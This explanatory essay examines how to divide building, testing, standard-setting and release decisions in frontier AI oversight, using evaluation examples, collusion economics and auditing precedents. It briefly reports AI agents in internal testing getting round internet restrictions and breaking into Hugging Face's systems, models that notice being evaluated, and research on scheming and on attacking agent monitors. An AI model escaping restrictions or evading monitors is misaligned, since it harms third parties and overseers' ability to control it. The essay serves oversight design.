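# Separating monitoring bodies from decision-makers and developers in frontier AI oversight

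## The bodies that build, assess and decide on frontier AI

Oversight of frontier AI means checking the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and deciding how companies may use and sell them. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An assessor is any public or private body that tests a developer's models or monitors its safety practices; many writers say "evaluator" or "auditor" instead. A decision authority is whoever can act on an assessor's findings, for example by delaying a release, restricting a model or fining its developer. Separating these roles means giving them to different organisations, or at least to people who do not share a boss, so that nobody assesses their own work or loses out by reporting a danger.

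The roles of developer, assessor and decision-maker currently overlap a good deal. Evaluators need data, logs and access to the model, all of which developers hold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers therefore largely dictate what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public learns and how to read the results. Its four writers all work at organisations with a stake in independent evaluation, but the developers' own documents support the conclusion, because they let the company judge when outside evaluation is appropriate or feasible. Anthropic's safety framework provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible" (both quoted in Charnock, Williams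 and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

### What a dangerous capability evaluation yields

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Other evaluations look for bad behaviour, such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures.

In an invented case, an assessor wants to know whether a new model can break into a computer network without human help. Its engineers build a small practice network with no connection to the internet, leave one known security flaw in it and hide a line of text on the innermost machine. They give the model a command line and tell it to retrieve the text. After a fixed number of steps, they stop the model, wipe the network and start again. The model retrieves the text in 12 of 40 attempts.

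This version of the model, with these tools and on this network, succeeded in 30% of its 40 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 18% to 45%. If the model had failed all 40 times, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 7%, and it might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more steps.

Real tests have further weaknesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, on how hard it is to draw conclusions from a test about settings other than the one tested. It also cites OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who fears that models now notice so much about their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen still thinks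 some findings are strong, including the evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve a long-term goal.

The 30% figure still has some value, but it is not enough to establish whether the model is safe to release. Someone has to interpret it, and that person's incentives affect the interpretation.

### The functions of oversight

Seven separate jobs surround a test like this one.

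- Building: training the model, and repairing it after a bad result.
- Setting standards: choosing the tests and fixing, preferably in advance, what result counts as dangerous. In the example, someone might write that a success rate above 20% calls for extra safeguards.
- Assessing: running the 40 attempts and reporting what happened.
- Deciding: releasing the model, delaying it, or releasing it with restrictions.
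- Enforcing: making a decision or a rule stick, through fines, court orders or withdrawal from the market.
- Paying for assessment: covering the assessor's staff and computing costs.
- Overseeing the assessors: checking that they are competent and independent, and disqualifying those who are not.

One body can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer can build a model, set the threshold it is tested against, pay for and run the tests, and decide to release it.

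### Who holds them in late 2026

The table lists the powers of the main bodies. It includes the US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, because a 2026 executive order gave it a role in testing.

| Body | What it may demand | Whether it can stop a release | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety team | Models, logs and staff time, as far as the company's framework and managers allow. | No. It can recommend a delay, and management decides. | The company's executives |
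| A developer's board or oversight body | Reports and explanations from management. | Yes at OpenAI, where a board committee can delay a release. Anthropic's trust acts through the directors it appoints. | The company's owners, within the limits of its charter and company law |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Only what their agreement with the developer grants. | No. They can publish, where the agreement lets them. | Their own boards and funders |
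| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by statute. Developers give it access by agreement. | No. It tests and advises. | UK ministers, through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Nothing by statute. Developers share models voluntarily. | No. | The Commerce Department |
| US National Security Agency | Early access to models above a classified cyber threshold, from developers that take part. | No. The scheme is voluntary. | The secretary of defense and the president |
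| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model, under the EU AI Act. | Not in advance, since the Act has no licensing step. The Commission can later ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. | The European Commission, of which it is part |

A developer's safety team runs the tests that the company's framework calls for. The company writes this framework, which is also the main source of standards. The team sits below bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to take serious or unresolved concerns to such bodies.

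The private assessors look for different things. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how capable models are at long tasks and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research specialises in assessing models for scheming, in which a model covertly acts against the intentions of the people who run it. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, for strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human prompting. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

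Private assessors can insist on very little, as a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, shows. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among assessors, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up getting four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". No law in force in the United States changes that, though Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028.

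Governments have more standing but, in Britain and America, hardly more power. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release with their developers' consent. Its American counterpart recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an office with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent head, it has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. It still helps to set standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the center worked with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency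 to draw up ten practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training and testing.

The NSA's role comes from Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, which set up classified testing of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a model that meets the standard before they release it to "trusted partners", a group of firms that get it early. Outsiders cannot easily judge the scheme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

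The EU AI Office is the only one of these public bodies backed by a law that carries penalties. It can request documents and evaluate models, and fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is less strict about the use of outside assessors, which NPR describes as recommended and not required. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice goes further, and Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

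Two functions on the list, overseeing assessors and enforcing rules, have no settled holder. Hardly anyone oversees the assessors. AEF-1 covers their working conditions and conflicts of interest, but they adopt it voluntarily. The chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind it, is also head of governance at Transluce. Under a California law, the state will designate qualified assessors, but developers do not have to use them. Enforcement in the United States tends to come after the damage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit may change how a company behaves in future, but it comes too late to hold back the model that caused the trouble.

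In most cases the developer still decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that the usual sequence is testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides. Outside results are advisory. OpenAI calls independent evaluations a supplement to those it runs under its own framework.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls voluntary commitments by the laboratories "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. Rost also borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this test, someone must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it and impose consequences. METR or the British institute can supply much of the observation, but neither can compel an answer or penalize a bad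 one.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and the September pledges

Until 2026 most outside assessors tested models shortly before release, by sending requests through an external interface and studying the replies. The summer's incidents exposed a gap in that arrangement, because the harm came from inside the developers and before any release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Even an authority with full power over releases would have had no release decision to make when the agents broke out. Other disclosures followed. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, and Anthropic reported incidents of its own.

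METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR had tried something similar at Anthropic in March, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

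In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The voluntary document includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

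Anthropic admitted a METR team in October. In November OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers complained that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee conduct a first compliance review by 31 January 2027. The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies keep their commitments.

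## Which functions to keep apart and which to combine

Giving each of the seven jobs to a different organisation would be slow, expensive and often pointless. Few people would object, for example, if the authority that orders a model off the market also checks that it has been withdrawn. Combining jobs becomes a problem when doing one gives a body a reason to do another badly. Four such pairs recur in proposals for AI oversight: building and assessing; assessing and deciding; setting standards and testing against them; and paying for an assessment and choosing who does it.

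### Four pairs that can conflict

A developer that tests its own model stands to lose money from a bad result, and it can avoid one without falsifying anything. In the earlier example, a model broke into a practice network in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%, against a threshold of 20%. A team hoping for a lower figure could give the model vaguer instructions or fewer steps, and each choice would look reasonable by itself. An outside assessor with no product to launch has less reason to make such choices.

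Outside assessors, though, know less about a model than its developers, who know what data they used, which tools bring out its abilities and what odd behaviour turned up during training. An assessor without that knowledge may get a low success rate because of poor testing, and a falsely reassuring result can do more harm than no result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom suggested a division of labour. Developers would produce at least a baseline risk model, meaning a structured estimate of how an AI system could lead to harm. Outside evaluators would then check it, challenge it or extend it with information of their own. This division seems right, because developers should keep testing their models even when outsiders test them too.

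The workshop was stricter about consultancy. An organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer, since it could be judging safeguards it helped design. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Their precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

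The conflict between assessing and deciding is less obvious, because the person doing both may have no stake in the developer. An official who will have to defend delaying a popular product has a reason to blame the 30% on an unrealistic practice network, while one who already wants to stop the release has a reason to overlook the network's faults. The problem gets worse after approval, because any later evidence that the model is dangerous is also evidence that the official made a mistake. Someone who only reports the figure has less reason to slant the assessment.

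But a report omits some of what the engineers who ran the test know, such as how close the 28 failures came to succeeding and whether one more day would have changed the result. A separate decision-maker may never think to ask about this, and cannot go directly to the engineers to request a 41st attempt.

A body that both sets standards and runs tests may be tempted to raise a threshold after seeing the result, for example from 20% to 35%, or to write standards around the tests it already knows how to run. It may also be slow to admit that a test it once endorsed no longer works. But testers are usually the first to notice this, and a standards body that never runs tests will find out late. Fixing the threshold and the method in writing beforehand is a cheaper remedy than creating a second organisation. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to record a plan before testing begins and to justify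 any later change to it.

The most familiar pair of functions is choosing an assessor and paying for the assessment. A company that does both can reward a lenient assessor with more work, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If the company pays but someone else chooses, the company can no longer offer that reward. But it also can't pick an assessor who already understands its systems, and whoever chooses needs enough expertise to make a good match.

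### Why silence is worth buying

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) gives the classic account of why an overseer might hide what it knows. In the model, an agent does work for a principal and knows how difficult the work is. The principal has neither the time nor the skill to find this out, so it hires a supervisor, who sometimes discovers the truth and sometimes discovers nothing. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

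For example, suppose a job costs the agent 60 in easy conditions and 100 in hard ones, and only the agent knows which apply. The principal needs the job done either way, so it must offer 100. In easy conditions the agent keeps the extra 40, which economists call an information rent. If the supervisor can prove that conditions are easy, the principal needs to pay only 60.

An honest report therefore costs the agent 40, so the agent would pay the supervisor up to 40 to report finding nothing. The principal cannot tell a bribed supervisor from one who really found nothing. The principal can defeat the bribe by paying the supervisor 40 for producing the proof, but then pays 60 to the agent and 40 to the supervisor, and saves nothing.

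The principal can recover some of this by lowering the supervisor's basic wage, since the supervisor can expect occasional rewards. But a supervisor who dislikes risk will want compensation for the uncertain income, which limits the saving. The principal can also accept less work from the agent when nobody can prove what conditions are like. This reduces the agent's rent, and so the money available for bribes, but less gets done. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation.

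In later versions of the model, a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent, because the supervisor has to conceal it and might get caught. If a secret payment costs the agent 40 but is worth only 25 to the supervisor, the principal can keep the supervisor honest with a reward of 25 instead of 40. Bans on owning a developer's shares, and waiting periods before an assessor can take a job there, work in the same way by making it harder for the developer to buy the assessor's silence.

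### Where the model fits AI assessment

In AI oversight, the developer is the agent, the assessor is the supervisor, and the principal is whichever authority, or public, relies on the assessor's report. Much of the model carries over. The principal usually cannot repeat the tests, and a report that delays a release can cost the developer far more than the assessor's annual budget. Instead of cash, a developer can offer another contract, better access next time or a job, and assessors may not even think of these as payment. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and that the two groups often share friends and ideas about risk. Such ties could produce lenient findings without any bargain, a possibility the model leaves out.

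Tirole's assumption about access fits AI oversight worst. His supervisor has a way of observing that the agent does not control, but an AI assessor often sees only what the developer shows it, and a developer has no need to bribe an assessor to hide something the assessor never found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) comes closer to this situation by extending the model to include a deal, struck before any monitoring happens, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. The supervisor still has to agree to that deal, whereas a developer can cut a test short on its own, as SecureBio's four days with Astra illustrate. Rewarding honest reports does not address this problem. It helps more to let assessors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, so that a developer cannot pass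 by withholding information.

Whether anyone can check the evidence also matters a great deal. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that when a supervisor monitors how hard the agent works, the threat of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard", or verifiable, information. If nobody can verify anything in the report, the principal in Tirole's model cannot use it. In some later models, such reports are useful under narrow conditions, one of which is that bribes lose value. AI assessments contain both kinds of evidence. A log of a successful break-in is fairly hard, because another engineer can rerun the attack. The opinion that a model is unlikely to deceive its users is soft, and so is the judgement that an assessor searched thoroughly and found nothing. The favourable findings that a developer would like to buy therefore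 tend to be the hardest to verify.

Two further differences from the model have opposite effects. In the model, the agent knows the truth from the start, whereas a developer may not know what its system can do. A developer that wants to avoid a disaster benefits from discoveries like the ones METR made at Anthropic, which makes the relationship less hostile than the model implies. The model also assumes that the principal wants to hear the truth, but a government that has staked its economic or military plans on a developer's success might prefer not to.

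### Two designs that divide the work

Kalkar and colleagues base their design on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors licensed by a public or other independent authority to check AI systems against set criteria. They use four principles to divide the labour.

- Findings are "evidence, not verdicts". An IVO reports what it found, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows.
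- Those who set rules do not apply them. Lawmakers decide which risks call for an evaluation, standards bodies write the criteria, and neither of them runs tests.
- Those who apply rules do not police themselves. A designation body licenses IVOs and reviews their work, but conducts no evaluations. Other bodies certify individual evaluators and settle disputes.
- Those who pay do not control the evaluation. Companies pay into a compulsory fund, and its administrator picks the IVO.

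One example given for the scheme is a tutoring program that a company has built on a frontier model. A selection committee would assign an IVO with expertise in both AI and education, and the fund would pay it for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of what it found. The developer, the tutoring company, schools, teachers and parents would then get versions of the findings with different amounts of confidential detail.

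The principle about evidence and verdicts is harder to follow than it sounds. An IVO verifies whether a system meets specified requirements, and it would end each evaluation with a public statement of the overall result. If a law or an insurance contract attaches a consequence to that result, the IVO has in effect made the decision. Reporting that the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts leaves more for a regulator to decide than reporting that it failed the evaluation.

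The scheme also needs many institutions. Kalkar and colleagues list 15 kinds of participant, including courts, insurers and the public, and admit that several of the central ones do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. They compromise on separation themselves by placing the fund administrator inside the designation body, because they think this is more efficient than a freestanding organisation, though the administrator has its own governance.

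Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) divide the work differently in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards institute, NIST, and Kat Duffy is at the Council on Foreign Relations. Their paper responds to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American brokerage industry pays for its own regulation under government supervision. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

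FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them and punishes them. It tries to protect its independence through a board on which public members must outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest and the board's priorities can drift. They would separate three functions from the start, in both structure and funding.

Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies would not pay for them. Industry would pay for testing infrastructure, the shared equipment and software that every assessor uses, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which would also make different assessors' results comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, a research institution with experience of classified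 work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

This directs the companies' money to the work where their engineering skill is most useful and keeps it from influencing how safety is defined. The separation is incomplete, though, because whoever builds the practice network in the earlier example decides which flaw it contains and what tools the model gets, and those choices affect the success rate as much as a written standard does. Unless the specification settled these details, industry would do so while building the equipment. None of the three functions covers deciding what to do about a result. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that no wider system yet exists to turn assessments into changes in how companies deploy their models.

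### The case for officials who can both look and act

Bank supervisors both assess companies and decide what to do about them, and their example is the best argument against separating the two functions. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can gather information that a company would not otherwise disclose, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at every level. They also have discretion over how to act on what they learn, for example by offering quiet advice, requiring a change, delaying a product or starting a formal enforcement case.

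The power to assess a company and the power to decide what happens to it are each more useful when combined. A company has good reason to answer questions from someone who can delay its next product. It also has reason to volunteer bad news, since, as Wills points out, candour can earn it lighter oversight. An assessor with no say over the outcome cannot threaten delay or offer lighter oversight. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved, whereas a bank supervisor who met a similar obstacle could penalise the bank.

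Supervisors also build expertise by staying close to a company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. People who spend years with one institution learn whose reassurances to believe and which reports leave out unfavorable information. They pass on little of this knowledge when they send a written finding to another agency.

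Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Real authority depends on who has the information. An official may have the legal power to block a model but still have to accept whatever the assessor recommends, in which case the assessor decides without having to answer for the decision. Or the developer's engineers may know so much more than the official that the decision stays with them. In the theory, who holds formal authority also affects who has information, plausibly because people put less effort into finding things out when they cannot act on what they learn.

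Fully dividing oversight among separate bodies may also weaken accountability. If a model caused a disaster after passing through such a system, the assessor could say that it only reported a success rate, the regulator that it relied on the assessor, and the standards body that everyone followed the approved method. All three might be telling the truth. With a single supervisor, a legislature would at least know which body to question.

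For AI, Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and would spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay releases, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about models that developers use internally and have not announced. A regime that begins when a company submits a finished model for release misses these models, and July's attack came from a developer's internal testing.

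*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes federal legislation based on similar ideas. The government would set minimum standards, examine every large developer and impose every binding penalty. One group of federal staff would test models, while a standing team like the Federal Reserve's would examine safety practices. ARI wants both because each can find problems the other misses. Testing can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has not responded, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test.

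The blueprint distinguishes two questions an examiner might answer: whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. ARI would let private assessors help with the first, because they can check the developer's conduct against a fixed text. It would never delegate the second, because deciding whether a framework is good enough also shapes the next round of standards.

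Any transfer of work to private assessors would happen in stages, and only for risks where the government had certified that there were enough assessors. At first, federal examiners would do all the work. Later, they would examine each developer alongside an accredited assessor chosen by the developer. In the last stage, two private assessors would do most of the work, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Federal staff would still carry out some examinations at every stage, to maintain their skills and to check the private results against their own. ARI expects the government to run short of staff time before it runs short of competence.

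This contradicts the principle that those who set rules should not apply them. ARI relies on other safeguards. Updated standards could never give the public a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle, so a regulator would struggle to raise the 20% threshold after an awkward result. Courts would check the most drastic power, an emergency order to halt a model, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a judge to extend it.

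### Replies, and separation inside one agency

Wills acknowledges that supervision is open to abuse. Supervisors may defer to companies that know more and pay much better, or use their discretion arbitrarily. They may obstruct useful products, and companies may struggle to know what compliance requires. Their files would attract hackers, and their remit might expand until they paid less attention to the worst risks. Working closely with a company gives supervisors their expertise, but it also makes it easier for them to adopt the company's point of view. Much of their work is confidential, so outsiders may not notice when this happens. Bank regulators try to limit this risk by moving supervisors between institutions, restricting the jobs they can take afterwards and examining one issue at several banks at once.

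The argument about leverage also applies only if assessors have leverage. British and American government assessors cannot block a release, so they give up no leverage by staying out of the decision. Combining assessment with decision-making would help only after a legislature had created the power to block releases.

Even then, an assessor could have the power to demand evidence but not to stop a release. A law could fine a developer for withholding logs and leave the release decision to someone else. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that makes binding rulings when a company refuses an assessor's request. Nguyen and colleagues would write multiyear funding and access to models into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. These measures would recover much of a supervisor's leverage over information, but not the informal bargaining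 in which a company fixes a problem early because the person asking might otherwise delay its product.

American administrative law lets one agency combine functions but assigns them to different people. By the 1940s, federal agencies were investigating companies, bringing cases against them and judging those cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let agencies keep all three functions, but an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except by appearing openly as a witness or as counsel. The official who presides over the hearing may not work under the investigators or consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency does not violate due process merely by both investigating and judging.

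An AI regulator could copy this. Its testing team would run the 40 attempts and present the results to a separate panel, and the developer could challenge them in the same hearing. The panel could ask how close the failed attempts came to succeeding, or order more attempts, without negotiating with another organisation. Both groups would share a laboratory and a security system, and one head would answer to the legislature for the result. This arrangement preserves most of what supporters of supervision value, though it loses some of the informality.

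The Act would not be enough by itself, however. These restrictions apply only when another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing, and agencies make most of their decisions less formally. They also exempt applications for initial licences, and permission to release a new model might well count as one. An AI statute would have to require this separation expressly.

The exemption for agency heads is more troubling. The members of a commission may approve an investigation and later vote on its outcome, and they control the careers and budgets of the people on both sides of the division. The division therefore protects a company from an investigator too attached to a case. It gives the public much less protection from an agency head who is too close to the company, because a developer that wins over the agency head has no need to approach the testers. The economists Jean-Jacques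 Laffont and David Martimort have argued for dividing the regulator itself for reasons like these.

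## Choosing and paying the assessor

In the issuer-pays model, a company chooses and pays whoever judges it. Bond issuers hire credit rating agencies this way, listed companies hire their auditors, and Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to assess its models. Even when they pay nothing, developers decide which outsiders get access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that this power worries experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This overlooks government testing but describes most private assessment fairly well.

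### What honesty costs an assessor

In this example, which uses invented figures, an assessor has tested a model and found something alarming. Its contract with the developer is worth $2 million, and it sees a 50% chance of losing the contract if it reports what it found, so reporting has an expected cost of $1 million. It could instead soften the report, perhaps by calling the practice network unrealistic. It sees a 5% chance that someone will find out and impose a $5 million penalty, so softening has an expected cost of $250,000, which is $750,000 less than reporting honestly.

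| Illustrative arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a softened report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, 5% chance of detection | $1 million | $0.25 million | Soften |
| Third party assigns, 5% chance of detection | $0 | $0.25 million | Report honestly |
| Developer chooses, 25% chance of detection | $1 million | $1.25 million | Report honestly |
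| Developer chooses, 25% chance of detection, $10 million of other business also at risk | $6 million | $1.25 million | Soften |

If a third party assigns the work, the developer can't punish the assessor by withholding the next contract, so the $1 million loss disappears. Even a small risk of detection then makes honesty cheaper for the assessor. If the developer still chooses the assessor, honesty is cheaper only when the chance of detection is above 20%. At 25%, it is cheaper by $250,000.

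In the last row, the assessor also sells the developer $10 million of other services and has the same 50% chance of losing all of the developer's business. An honest report now costs the assessor more, on average, than the $5 million penalty for softening it, so the assessor would do better financially by softening even if inspectors caught every softened report. This is why some rules forbid auditors to sell consulting to the companies they audit.

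The 25% is the chance of catching the assessor, which is lower than the chance of re-examining its work. If inspectors reopen a quarter of all reports but recognise only one softened report in five, the chance of detection falls back to 5%. The example also assumes that assessors weigh the gain from a softened report against the penalty, when many would refuse to mislead anyone at any price. Others may become lenient without noticing, and a penalty does little to deter someone who believes the report is fair.

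A developer can also get a favorable result when every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors test the same model and record success rates of 18%, 30% and 41% because each built a slightly different practice network. If the developer sees all three results and can publish just one, it will choose the 18%, which falls below the 20% threshold. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that this kind of shopping inflates credit ratings even if every agency reports truthfully. Honest ratings differ more when assets are more complex, so issuers gain more from choosing among them. Frontier models are at least as hard to judge as mortgage securities, so their assessments probably have the same problem.

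### Credit ratings, Enron and the inspection of auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and securities backed by risky mortgages received the top rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

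Those failures do not prove that the fees were to blame, since the agencies also used models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. The 1970s offer a cleaner comparison, because Moody's started charging bond issuers a few years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came from bonds that promised high fees or had weak credit, where an agency had most to gain from leniency.

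Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, is an example of the consulting problem in the last row of the table. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in late 2001. The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the partners who handled the account depended on Enron even though the firm as a whole did not.

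Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted consulting by auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. The board examines the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Compulsory fees on public companies and broker-dealers fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, though a committee of outside directors now hires them. Congress therefore left the $1 million loss in place and tried to deter softening.

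In 2023, inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The board picks many risky audits, so this figure overstates the failure rate across the profession, but twenty years of inspection have clearly not made careful auditing routine.

The inspectors also had conflicts of interest. Former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, with help from a board employee who wanted a job there. KPMG staff then revised the files for those audits. The firm admitted the facts in 2019 and paid the SEC $50 million. Re-checks deter auditors only if they can't find out about them in advance, so whoever selects the reports for re-checking needs the same job restrictions as the assessors.

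In 2010 Congress nearly changed who chooses the credit rating agency for some new securities. The Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never set up such a board.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system.

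The researchers changed several things at once for the treatment plants. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent technical staff repeated about a fifth of the readings, and auditors didn't know in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

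Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings at the control plants and were 80% less likely to do so at the treatment plants. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms or on poor equipment.

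Emissions from plants in the treatment group also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because they risked the regulator's harshest penalties.

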